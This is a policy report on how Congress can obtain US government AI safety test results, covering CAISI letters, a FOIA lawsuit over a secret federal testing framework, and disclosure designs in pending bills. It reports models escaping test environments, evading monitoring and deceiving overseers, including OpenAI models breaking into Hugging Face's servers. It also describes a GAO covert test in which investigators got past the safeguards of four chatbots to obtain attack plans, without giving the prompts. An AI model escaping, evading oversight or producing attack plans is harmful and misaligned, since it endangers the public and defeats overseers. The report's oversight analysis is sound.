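Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August with four questions and asked for answers by 1 September. In the most direct question, he asked Lutnick to justify the removal of two CAISI directors, the deletion of documents about the testing agreements and the decision to block CAISI's reports.

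Khanna's other questions were about Chinese models. He asked how the Commerce Department would respond to the weak safeguards CAISI had found in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and how it would measure the risks from such models while CAISI had no permanent director. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Citing press reports, he said the center had stopped publishing results on that subject, although under the AI Action Plan it was supposed to publish them "as appropriate". Lutnick could easily cite that qualifier to reply that the center had done nothing wrong.

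The letter, released by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), is inconsistent about how one of the directors, Chris Fall, left, stating in one place that he resigned in July and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him. Khanna also asked for the justification of each action without first asking whether it had happened, so Lutnick could dispute the press reports and leave the questions unanswered. He would have found it harder to avoid a question about who gave the instruction to stop publishing, on what date, and which reports were waiting at the time.

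The fourth letter was bipartisan. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House task force on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee announced the letter on 13 October in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

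Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration to give CAISSI, as the center was by then called, enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted CAISSI, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified outside testers adding to the government's work. They pointed to tens of thousands of incidents, which companies and researchers were examining, in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. Cantwell, who had a long-standing interest in the subject, argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* that experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security should lead the testing of the most advanced models.

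More testing would give the government better evidence, but Congress would not automatically see it, because a center with a larger budget could run more tests without publishing any of the results.

### What the letters show about Congress's knowledge

Budd's only source for the order to stop publishing was the Journal's article. Khanna cited the Journal, Transformer, Axios and the Washington Post. A member of Congress who relies only on news articles can't tell which evaluations the government is withholding, so can't easily ask for one by name.

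The published letters do not show whether the administration replied, because an agency can answer a letter privately and the member who wrote it can keep the answer private. On 16 September, two weeks after the Democrats' deadlines, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". This is weak evidence that the administration had not replied, because the groups were campaigning for binding rules and might not have known about a private briefing.

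It is also hard to know whether any committee has received CAISI's results in private, since committees often say little about closed briefings. None of the three summer letters mentions one. Warner's signature is a small clue. He is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senator Warner's office, 2026) and is better placed than most senators to get a classified briefing, yet he signed a letter asking which agencies evaluate the models. He may not have been able to find out, or he may have known and wanted an answer he could discuss in public.

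### What Congress can do besides write letters

A letter from one senator has no legal force, but committees have stronger tools. They can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, arrange closed briefings, attach conditions to funding and ask for audits.

At a hearing, members can follow up on a vague answer immediately, but the witness may still not give a better one. On 22 July, the House Science Committee questioned Kratsios about reports that his office was diverting money from the National Science Foundation. He said he was "not familiar with those details" and referred the questioner to the foundation. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) then wrote to demand a briefing, complaining that as members of the minority they could not compel him to be forthright at a hearing. Kratsios was also among the recipients of three of the four letters about AI testing, which was not at issue in this dispute.

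The minority party cannot compel testimony because committees act by majority vote. A subpoena needs either a committee vote or the approval of the chair, if the committee has given the chair that power. The majority chooses the chair, who also controls the schedule. Minority members can usually invite a witness of their own, but an official can decline.

An old federal statute lets any five members of the Senate's homeland security committee, or any seven members of the House oversight committee, demand information from an agency without the majority's agreement. But the courts have not settled whether members can enforce such a demand.

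Budd had more options than the Democrats in the summer of 2026 because his party controlled the Senate. As chairman of the subcommittee on science, he had presided over a hearing on the AI Action Plan the previous September (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2025), and he could have sought one on the pause. He may have chosen a polite letter instead because a public hearing would have meant challenging a president of his own party.

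Officials can resist even a subpoena. The President can claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice within the executive branch. The claim would be stronger for a recommendation to restrict a model than for the test score that led to it. If an official refuses to comply, Congress can hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and seldom does so when the President has ordered the refusal. Congress can also sue, which may take years.

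Companies can't claim executive privilege, and evaluators usually give them the results first. A committee could therefore subpoena a developer for the findings CAISI sent it. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement would not override the subpoena, although the developer could not give classified findings to people not cleared to see them. Senators have already asked companies for more openness without a subpoena. In letters in December 2025, a group that included Katie Britt compared system cards to nutrition labels (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025) and asked companies to keep disclosing what they learned about security and user safety.

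Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason to refuse a congressional committee than to refuse a journalist. FOIA states that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. The executive branch interprets "Congress" here as committees and their chairs, and treats other members much like the public. Under that interpretation, Khanna's request carried less weight in August than it would have if his committee's chair had signed it.

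Closed briefings deal with most of the security objections. Members of Congress don't need clearances to receive classified information, though their staff do, and agencies limit who sees the most sensitive material. But as with private evidence to a British committee, members can't repeat what they hear, even to explain a vote.

Companies may also worry that members of Congress will reveal secrets they learn in private briefings. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in congressional proceedings, so a company could not sue a member who read out a secret at a hearing. Committees can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which facts will stay private and by keeping the documents in a secure room.

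Congress could also use its control over funding. It could require CAISI to deliver its results to certain committees by a fixed date, or withhold part of a budget until it does. Roll Call reported that a House bill to establish the center in law would also authorize funding for it. But withholding money from a center with only $10 million a year would mainly hurt the evaluators, who did not order the pause. Withholding it from the Secretary's office would put pressure on the right people. The President could veto a bill containing either condition.

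### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take over in January, when they will chair the committees, schedule hearings and have the votes to issue subpoenas. Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has promised to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). If the parties follow their usual practice, Cantwell will chair the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST.

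A congressional committee could make the questions in the August letters much harder to ignore. Its chair could call CAISSI's director and ask how many reports on American models the center has finished but not published. If the director refused to answer, the committee could demand a list of those reports and ask the companies for their copies of the results.

Khanna's position is less certain because the House must renew select committees like his in each new Congress. The administration will also keep its privilege claims and its control of classification. Because companies can still withdraw from testing, the new chairs will have to decide how much to demand in public and how much to accept in private.

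### The auditors' own tests

Hassan could get some evidence without waiting for a majority because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, accepts requests from the senior minority members of committees as well as from chairs. Pfluger (2026), a Republican congressman, used the same route in March, writing to GAO about terrorists' use of AI.

GAO usually reviews what government agencies do, but for Hassan it tested commercial products. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, is dated 16 October 2026, and GAO released it to the public on 18 November.

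The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI platforms. After talking to experts, they settled on two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the platforms A to D. They then tried to get each platform to produce a plan for its assigned attack, without telling the platform's developer.

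Each of the four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques, and in less than 12 hours each platform produced a plan that named specific targets. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, and concluded that they were viable.

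The plans contained errors. Mascaro reported that one platform put roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but it was concerned that the platforms had assembled it into a plan within hours, rather than the weeks or months it might otherwise take.

For safety reasons, GAO withheld the prompts and technical instructions. It also did not disclose which platform produced which plan. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, explained these decisions in an interview described in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

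Leaving out the names matters less here than in AISI's comparison of Model A and Model B, because GAO listed the four products and reported that all four had failed. A senator can therefore ask any of the four chief executives why the safeguards failed, but can't tell which company's product gave the most dangerous help or which resisted longest.

### How the companies responded

All four developers told GAO they had improved their products since the tests. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained.

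Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also objected to the comparison between models. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). It is not clear whether the companies received enough detail to reproduce the tests.

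Anthropic's objection to a comparison is reasonable, since GAO tested each platform only once and did not give all four the same task. If Platform A gave a more detailed plan than Platform C, the reason might be a weaker safeguard, an easier scenario or luck.

One test per platform is also too few to estimate reliably how often a particular platform would fail, but the four results together provide more evidence. Suppose every platform has the same chance, p, of producing a plan when an investigator spends up to 12 hours trying. The chance that all four do so is p⁴. If p were 0.3, that would happen less than 1% of the time, and even if p were 0.47, only about 5% of the time. So it is unlikely that all four failures were rare accidents. This calculation applies to persistent investigators who know how to get round safeguards, not to an ordinary user who asks once.

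One company measured the results differently. Its representatives said that, of the more than 300 prompts GAO had sent, about a third received harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third led the model to suggest something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO had still obtained the information it was after. His answer is persuasive, because an attacker needs only one prompt to work. The company's figures are also useful, because they show that its safeguards forced GAO to keep trying, and each extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice an attack.

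GAO's tests could not show how much the platforms would help a real attacker, who might have found the same information with a search engine. AISI came closer to measuring this for biology by comparing people who used a model with people who had only the internet. GAO would need a similar comparison to support its claim that a platform saves weeks or months.

### Testing a released product and testing before release

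GAO did not need a testing agreement, because anyone can open a chatbot account. It accepted no confidentiality terms, and no company could threaten to withdraw access to its next model. Since the companies didn't know about the tests, they couldn't prepare for them. GAO decided for itself what to withhold from the public.

GAO also tested what customers use, so its investigators faced the same filters, account checks and suspensions that a criminal would face. An institute that receives a model a month before launch may not see its final safeguards. An MP said this happened to AISI with GPT-5.5. GAO's test may therefore be more relevant for a committee that wants to know whether a company keeps its public safety promises.

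However, GAO could test only models that were already on sale, so its findings came too late to affect the decision to release them. The report became public about seven months after the tests, and by then the companies could fairly say that their products had changed. An evaluator with early access can tell the developer about a weakness in time to fix it.

GAO also had to test models with their safeguards in place, so it could not measure what they would do without them. CAISI can measure this because developers give it versions with reduced safeguards. This matters most for biological weapons and advanced cyber-attacks, where the abilities a model's safeguards hide may be more important than its usual answers.

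Congress could use GAO to compare the two kinds of evidence. GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, so a committee could ask it to audit CAISI's work. All four developers in the covert tests have testing agreements with the center. An auditor could check whether CAISI's evaluators had already found the weaknesses those tests exposed, when they told the companies, and whether the companies fixed them before release. GAO could then report the answers to Congress without publishing any prompts.

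## The lawsuit over the US framework for testing models before release

In September 2026 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies to obtain the rules under which the government reviews new AI models. The agencies found 30 relevant records and withheld every page. The case, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, mainly concerns the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. The group wants the framework's text, the names of its participants and the legal authority for it.

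Protect Democracy has not asked for test results and, according to its *Complaint* (2026), does not want the classified benchmarks or the threshold for covered models either. Even if it won completely, a legislator would learn how the government tests models but not how any model performed.

### Who has seen the framework

An unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official did not claim the framework was classified, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

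On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that were not invited still did not know the details, Axios reported.

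Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with the lawsuit, summarises the parts of the framework that leaked. The framework reportedly covers only closed-source models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, but it does not clearly define which capabilities count as advanced or what counts as a threat. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the company restricts its own employees' access, and logs record who uses the model. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. The summary does not cover what they do if they find a serious danger, or whether they tell Congress.

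### From the request to the refusal

FOIA lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond. It must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if an exemption covers only part of a record, it must release whatever else it can reasonably separate. A requester whose main activity is informing the public can ask for faster processing if the matter is urgent, and the agency has ten days to decide whether to grant it.

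Agencies often miss these deadlines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the request backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request.

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent almost identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) lists six kinds of record. Three cover the framework's text, its legal authority and the companies that joined or were invited. The other three cover the terms, members and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where the government and companies share information about software weaknesses. The group did not send a request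 to NIST or the NSA, so the searches would not normally reach the evaluators' own files.

El-Mallawany (2026), the Protect Democracy lawyer who filed the requests, says in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". That explanation is plausible, since ONCD (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests that summer. The science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security had not acknowledged the request by the end of August.

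Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that a court can make before deciding the case. It proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group conceded that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases, but it cited several cases, including one about the census, in which judges had set a date because the records would soon be useless.

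One reason for the hurry was that Congress had to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats and was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. The administration therefore needed Congress to renew it to support the program, but had not published the program's terms.

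The science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reported on 15 September, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that officials had blacked out nearly all of them. He could learn little more than that the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

The same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint filing with the government. It now asked for the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents identifying "trusted partners" (the organisations that get a model before its general release), and the legal authority for both programs. The request no longer listed the participating AI developers as a separate category. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an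 agreement between the two sides that month.

On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies in a letter. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages but would release none of them, and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny's blog post *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter.

The science office released the 132 pages, mostly blacked out, before the request was narrowed. The four agencies found the 60 pages in response to the narrower request and withheld them completely. The two sets may overlap, but nobody outside the government can check because of the redactions. At least one withheld record was not in the first release, since it dates from 17 September, two days after Marcus wrote about that release.

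An agency that withholds records in a lawsuit usually has to provide a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case. The index describes each record and gives the exemption, so that the requester can dispute the secrecy of a document it can't read. This is what the agencies listed:

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
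| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government began clearing partners for early access five weeks before it finished the framework, so at first it must have used other criteria, or none in writing. The index also lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies never gave companies written terms or the search missed them.

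Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none appears to have been made public since. Protect Democracy's published arguments date from 1 September, before the agencies had cited any exemption, so those arguments address some of the October claims only indirectly.

### Exemption 1: national security

Exemption 1 covers information the government has properly classified. The agencies applied it to the framework and the 28 messages. They wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", wording close to the test for Top Secret information.

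Secrecy is easier to defend for the messages than for the framework. A trusted partner can use a model with unusual hacking abilities before most organisations have had time to prepare for it. A foreign intelligence service with a list of partners would know whose accounts to break into, and some partners probably have weaker security than the developer. The framework could also contain sensitive material, such as how the government guards a model during the review.

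Protect Democracy argues that the framework is unclassified. The executive order classified only the benchmarking, the official who spoke to reporters conceded the point, and the White House showed the framework to private companies. These arguments are good but may not settle the matter. A court might give little weight to an anonymous remark. An agency can also classify a document after someone requests it, provided the government has not officially released it to the public. And company employees with security clearances can read classified papers.

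A judge would probably want to know when officials classified the seven pages. If they did so after 7 August, it would look like a response to the request. If they did so before 4 August, they would have to explain how they showed the contents to company staff, unless everyone in the room had a security clearance. Judges usually defer to the government on how much harm a disclosure would do, but they can read documents in private and could get through these seven pages quickly.

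### Exemption 3: secrecy under another law

For the framework and the messages, the agencies also rely on the 2015 cybersecurity law that Congress was considering whether to renew. It requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government under it. An indicator might be the address of a server that criminals use, and a defensive measure might be a technique for blocking them.

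If the records contain such information, the government has a strong case, because Congress left agencies no discretion to release it. Companies may have sent their lists of proposed partners to help protect networks, and the framework may describe security techniques they suggested.

But a list of customers is not obviously a threat indicator, and the government wrote the framework. Protect Democracy has not published a direct reply, but it argued in the complaint that the law shields companies that share information and gives the government no authority to run a clearinghouse. A similar argument would work here, since the law protects what companies tell the government and does not cover rules that the government gives to companies.

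The agencies could win on Exemption 1 and still lose on Exemption 3. A judge in the same court treated the two as essentially one question in *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), but the secrecy law in that case protected intelligence sources and methods, which were also the reason for classification. The 2015 law protects something much narrower than national security in general.

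### Exemption 4: confidential business information

The agencies cite Exemption 4 only for the 28 messages. They say the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national security purposes.

Customer lists are a standard example of commercial information, since a competitor could use one to take customers. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption for commercial information easier to use. It ruled that a company need not prove substantial competitive harm if it keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that expected its list to be published might also stop proposing partners, and hospitals or electricity companies could then lose the chance to fix their systems before attackers get a similar model.

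Protect Democracy wants the names so that the public can see whether access depends on "undue influence, favoritism, or other concerning criteria". This public interest argument is strong, but Exemption 4 has no general public interest test, unlike the British exemption for commercial interests. The group's better legal argument may be that the developer supplied only a list of customers, and the government decided which of them to approve.

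In practice, though, the government can't publish its choice of partners without revealing some of the customers. It therefore has a reasonable case for withholding the names, but a weaker one for withholding all 46 pages. Suppose officials told a developer in a message that they had approved 12 of the 40 organisations it proposed and rejected the others because they had no dedicated security team. The agencies could black out every name and still release the numbers and the reason. A legislator would then know the criterion and could ask whether it was fair to small hospitals.

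### Exemption 5: internal and presidential advice

Exemption 5 protects communications within the government that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. The agencies cite its privileges for communications with the President, advice given before a decision, and lawyers' advice to clients. They applied the exemption to the draft executive order and the framework.

They have a strong case for withholding the draft. It dates from nine days before President Trump signed the final order, and according to the index, it includes ONCD's discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. If the government had to publish such discussions, its lawyers might be reluctant to write down that a plan lacked a legal basis.

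However, the agencies also cite this draft as the record that covers the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If they have no other such record, the public can't learn from the lawsuit which law the government thinks it is using. Officials could name the law in a public statement without releasing any advice.

The exemption fits the framework less well. Protect Democracy says the document is final and that it asked for the rules, not internal deliberations. Courts have long held that the protection for advice does not cover a policy once the government adopts it, because otherwise agencies could operate under secret law. The White House also discussed the framework with outside companies, which makes it harder to call the framework an internal communication.

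The presidential communications privilege is the government's best reply, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. But it protects advice to the President and work done to prepare that advice, and a set of procedures for companies to follow does not look much like either.

### What a state legislator could not do

California state senator Josh Becker, who represents part of Silicon Valley, signed a statement for the court on 30 August, while the legislature was considering Senate Bill 813. The bill would set up a state commission to designate private organisations that check AI systems against safety standards, and companies could choose whether to take part. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, Becker (2026) wrote that these standards could cover cybersecurity and model autonomy, which the federal framework reportedly also covers. Legislators had to decide whether to copy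 the federal rules, add to them or depart from them, but he argued that they could not align state law with rules they could not see.

If the federal framework restricts access to a model for 30 days, even for the developer's employees, a California verification organisation might need access during that period and be unable to get it. Legislators who had read the framework could prevent this conflict with one sentence about timing.

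Becker also worried about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but he pointed to reports that federal officials still consider some of those laws invalid. Legislators can't draft a bill to avoid conflicting with federal rules they can't read. Becker also could not tell constituents whether there might be another shutdown like the one of Anthropic's models in June, or what criteria would be used to decide on one.

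He contrasted this secrecy with how California had handled its own bill. The legislature published every version, which made it possible for consumer advocates to read a provision on liability and object to it. The legislature then removed the provision, and the advocates withdrew their opposition.

Timing is the weakest part of Becker's case. He wrote that records released after the session could not inform the legislature's votes. But California's legislature normally has to pass its bills by 31 August in an election year, and Protect Democracy filed his declaration the next day, so a court order would probably have come too late to inform those votes. His other argument, that the state would need the federal text to put a new law into practice, still applied.

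Protect Democracy says Congress has not seen the framework either, though some members may have received a private briefing. The framework's text might answer some of the questions five Democratic senators asked in August, such as which agencies evaluate models.

### An advantage for the companies that know the rules

Critics argue that a company that has read the framework can plan for it. It can leave 30 days for the review, build the right kind of secure environment and prepare a list of customers to propose as partners. A smaller developer might discover these requirements only when its model is ready for release.

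Tom Chavez, an investor whose firm starts AI companies, told the court that a secret regime "structurally favors incumbents over new entrants". Chavez (2026) said in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* that he had built businesses under demanding privacy laws and could plan for them because they were public. He added that new companies "do not have government-relations departments".

The effect on rival developers may be smaller than he suggests, since the framework reportedly applies only to models with advanced capabilities, and few start-ups build those. Companies that build products on other developers' models are more exposed. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, Rothrock (2026) says his small legal software company lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June, in the middle of four large projects. He did not know whether to move engineers from product development to building a backup in case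 the company lost access again. The decision depended largely on whether the framework still allowed a suspension without notice.

Rothrock also complained of a "two-tier market", in which about 100 approved organisations get models early and his company can't find out whether its competitors are among them. That figure appears to come from the partial restoration of Mythos 5 in June, so it could differ under the finished framework. The government's October explanation partly supports his complaint, because if officials choose partners from the developers' customer lists, a business that isn't a customer of a leading developer may have no way to be chosen. Even customers can be left out, as Rothrock's company was paying Anthropic and still had no access.

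None of this shows that officials favored anyone. Justin Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press, told the court that he wanted to investigate whether political insiders had received better access but could not do so without the documents. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026) does not claim that favoritism occurred. Protect Democracy chose all of these witnesses to support its case, and the government has not published a reply to them.

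Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had also asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government, and that more public discussion would help it succeed.

Pressure had grown after July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent research groups published detailed accounts of the incident on 26 August. Protect Democracy contrasted their openness with the government's secrecy and pointed out that safety researchers could not tell whether the federal review tests for this kind of behavior.

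Some of those asking for publication support the review itself. Griff Bohm, whose firm invests in companies that check the safety of AI systems, told the court that "submitting models for review prior to release is a good idea". He wanted the text so that those companies could build products that meet the government's requirements.

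## Proposals for informing lawmakers without publishing everything

The Protect Democracy lawsuit will not give legislators any test results. Congress could get them by writing a duty to report results into one of the AI bills now under discussion. Drafters have several options between full publication and full secrecy, and a law could combine them:

| Design | What lawmakers get | What stays secret | Who decides |
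|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Main results for each model | Methods, test questions, company secrets | The institute, unless a minister can overrule it |
| Delayed publication | Most of the results, but late | Everything until a set date or event | Whoever controls the date or event |
| Private briefing | Detailed results, for a few members | Everything, from other members and the public | The officials who give the briefing |
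| Annual report | Totals and trends | Usually the names of models and companies | Officials, within limits set by law |
| Outside reviewer | A verdict on evidence they cannot see | The evidence itself | The company redacts, and the reviewer writes the verdict |

### A summary written from secret results

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) proposed that the law require developers to give test results to approved government bodies. Developers would test each model with and without its safeguards. They could keep sensitive details from the public if they shared the full methods and results with bodies such as the safety institutes, but their public reports would still have to meet a minimum standard.

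A legislator needs test results on both a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards to decide what to do about it. Suppose a model could help someone make a weapon but reliably refuses. A company might safely sell access to it through a monitored service, but should not let people download it, because they could remove the safeguards. A model that seldom refuses but has no dangerous abilities may be safe for now, though the company will need better safeguards before it releases a stronger one.

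Bowen and colleagues found that few companies had published both results. OpenAI published both for o1. Meta covered chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model.

At a minimum, Bowen and colleagues want companies to tell the public whether a model has crossed a set threshold of danger. This would protect the details of the tests, but it could hide how close a model came to the threshold. If the threshold were success in half of attempts, a company could give the same report for a model that succeeded 49% of the time as for one that succeeded 5%.

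The institute, rather than the company, could write the public summary. The summary could give the model's name and version, the date of the test, both results, and whether the developer had since fixed the problem. But the institute would need a legal right to publish without the company's consent, and some protection from its own government. CAISI's evaluators could have written an excellent summary in June 2026 and still had to withhold it.

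### What the FRONTIER Act would send to Congress

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, includes a yearly report, delayed publication and outside reviewers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in the House with four other members on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

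The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. By 1 January 2028, and each year after, the Under Secretary would send Congress a report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The report would leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets, a company's methods of preventing risks, public safety or national security.

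Most test results would not count as incidents. The definition covers stolen model weights, serious harm, loss of control, and deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. If a model lied to its overseers in 30 of 100 trials of such a test, the Under Secretary would not have to include that result in the yearly report.

Anonymity would also be hard to keep because so few companies build these models. Most readers would recognise OpenAI in any account of a model that broke into Hugging Face's servers. To keep the company anonymous, an official might have to report the episode only as "one loss of control".

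A yearly report works better for trends, which can be reported without names. For example, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate bill that Rep. Whitesides's office has promoted, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop new AI models on their own. A committee could learn a lot from a single graph of that trend.

Under the FRONTIER Act, legislators would learn more about particular models from the developers. A developer would have to publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it released a model. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to check their safety practices. The organisation would see unredacted material and report at least every six months. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

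The company would publish the summary of its own assessment, and would have to describe and justify the redactions. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could read the full report. Either of them, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could ask for a review of a redaction that seemed too broad. The bill gives members of Congress no such right. It also exempts reports sent to the Under Secretary from FOIA, so journalists could not obtain them that way.

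There is a more serious gap when a verifier decides that an earlier favorable finding "is no longer valid". The verifier must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days, but the duty to publish covers only the regular reports. A legislator could keep quoting the favorable report for months after the verifier had withdrawn its conclusion.

The bill might also miss some dangerous models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, more models could fall below it.

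In an emergency, Congress would have more information available to it. Before restricting a model as an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing. The department would also have to apply any relevant test methods it had published and attach the results. Senators had no such document to ask for when the administration restricted Fable 5 in June.

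### When a delay has no end

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could delay publishing its safety results if it released a model only to customers bound by confidentiality for security reasons. It would give the results to the Under Secretary immediately and publish them when it first released the model without those restrictions.

Withholding test results while a model is in restricted use is sensible when a few companies are using the model to repair their software before attackers get something similar. But a developer could keep a model in restricted use until replacing it, and so never have to publish the results. This problem could arise soon, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only.

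A fixed deadline for disclosure would be harder to avoid. Google's Project Zero, which looks for weaknesses in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. After 90 days, an AI institute could publish how often a model's safeguards failed and still withhold the prompts that defeated them. The deadline would need an exception for the worst cases, and Congress would have to decide who could grant it and for how long. Otherwise, officials might apply the exception to everything.

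### The other American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The article covers who tests models and who can stop a release, but does not mention a duty to report results to Congress. Because it is a short newsletter article, the omission is only weak evidence that the bills contain no such duty.

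Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would check the models. Congress would at least know that a model on sale had passed, but not by how much or whether officials had approved it despite a warning.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. This could help outsiders get the results under FOIA, because government staff would produce them. Congress could still add an exemption to the final bill.

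The bill's three sponsors promised "increased transparency from frontier labs" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That promise covers what companies disclose, but not what the government tells Congress about its own tests. One of the sponsors, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking comments on the text, so there is time to add a duty to report to Congress on those tests. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it becomes law, which would be the middle of 2028 even if it became law in January 2027.

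Obernolte has a separate bill, H.R. 9363, to put CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously, and it would give the center $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. Transformer reports that what appears to be the same bill would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority.

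Neither account mentions a duty to report test results. The bill would make the center harder to abolish, and Transformer expects it to make the center's present work more stable. But a White House official could still tell the center to stop publishing unless Congress also protects its right to publish.

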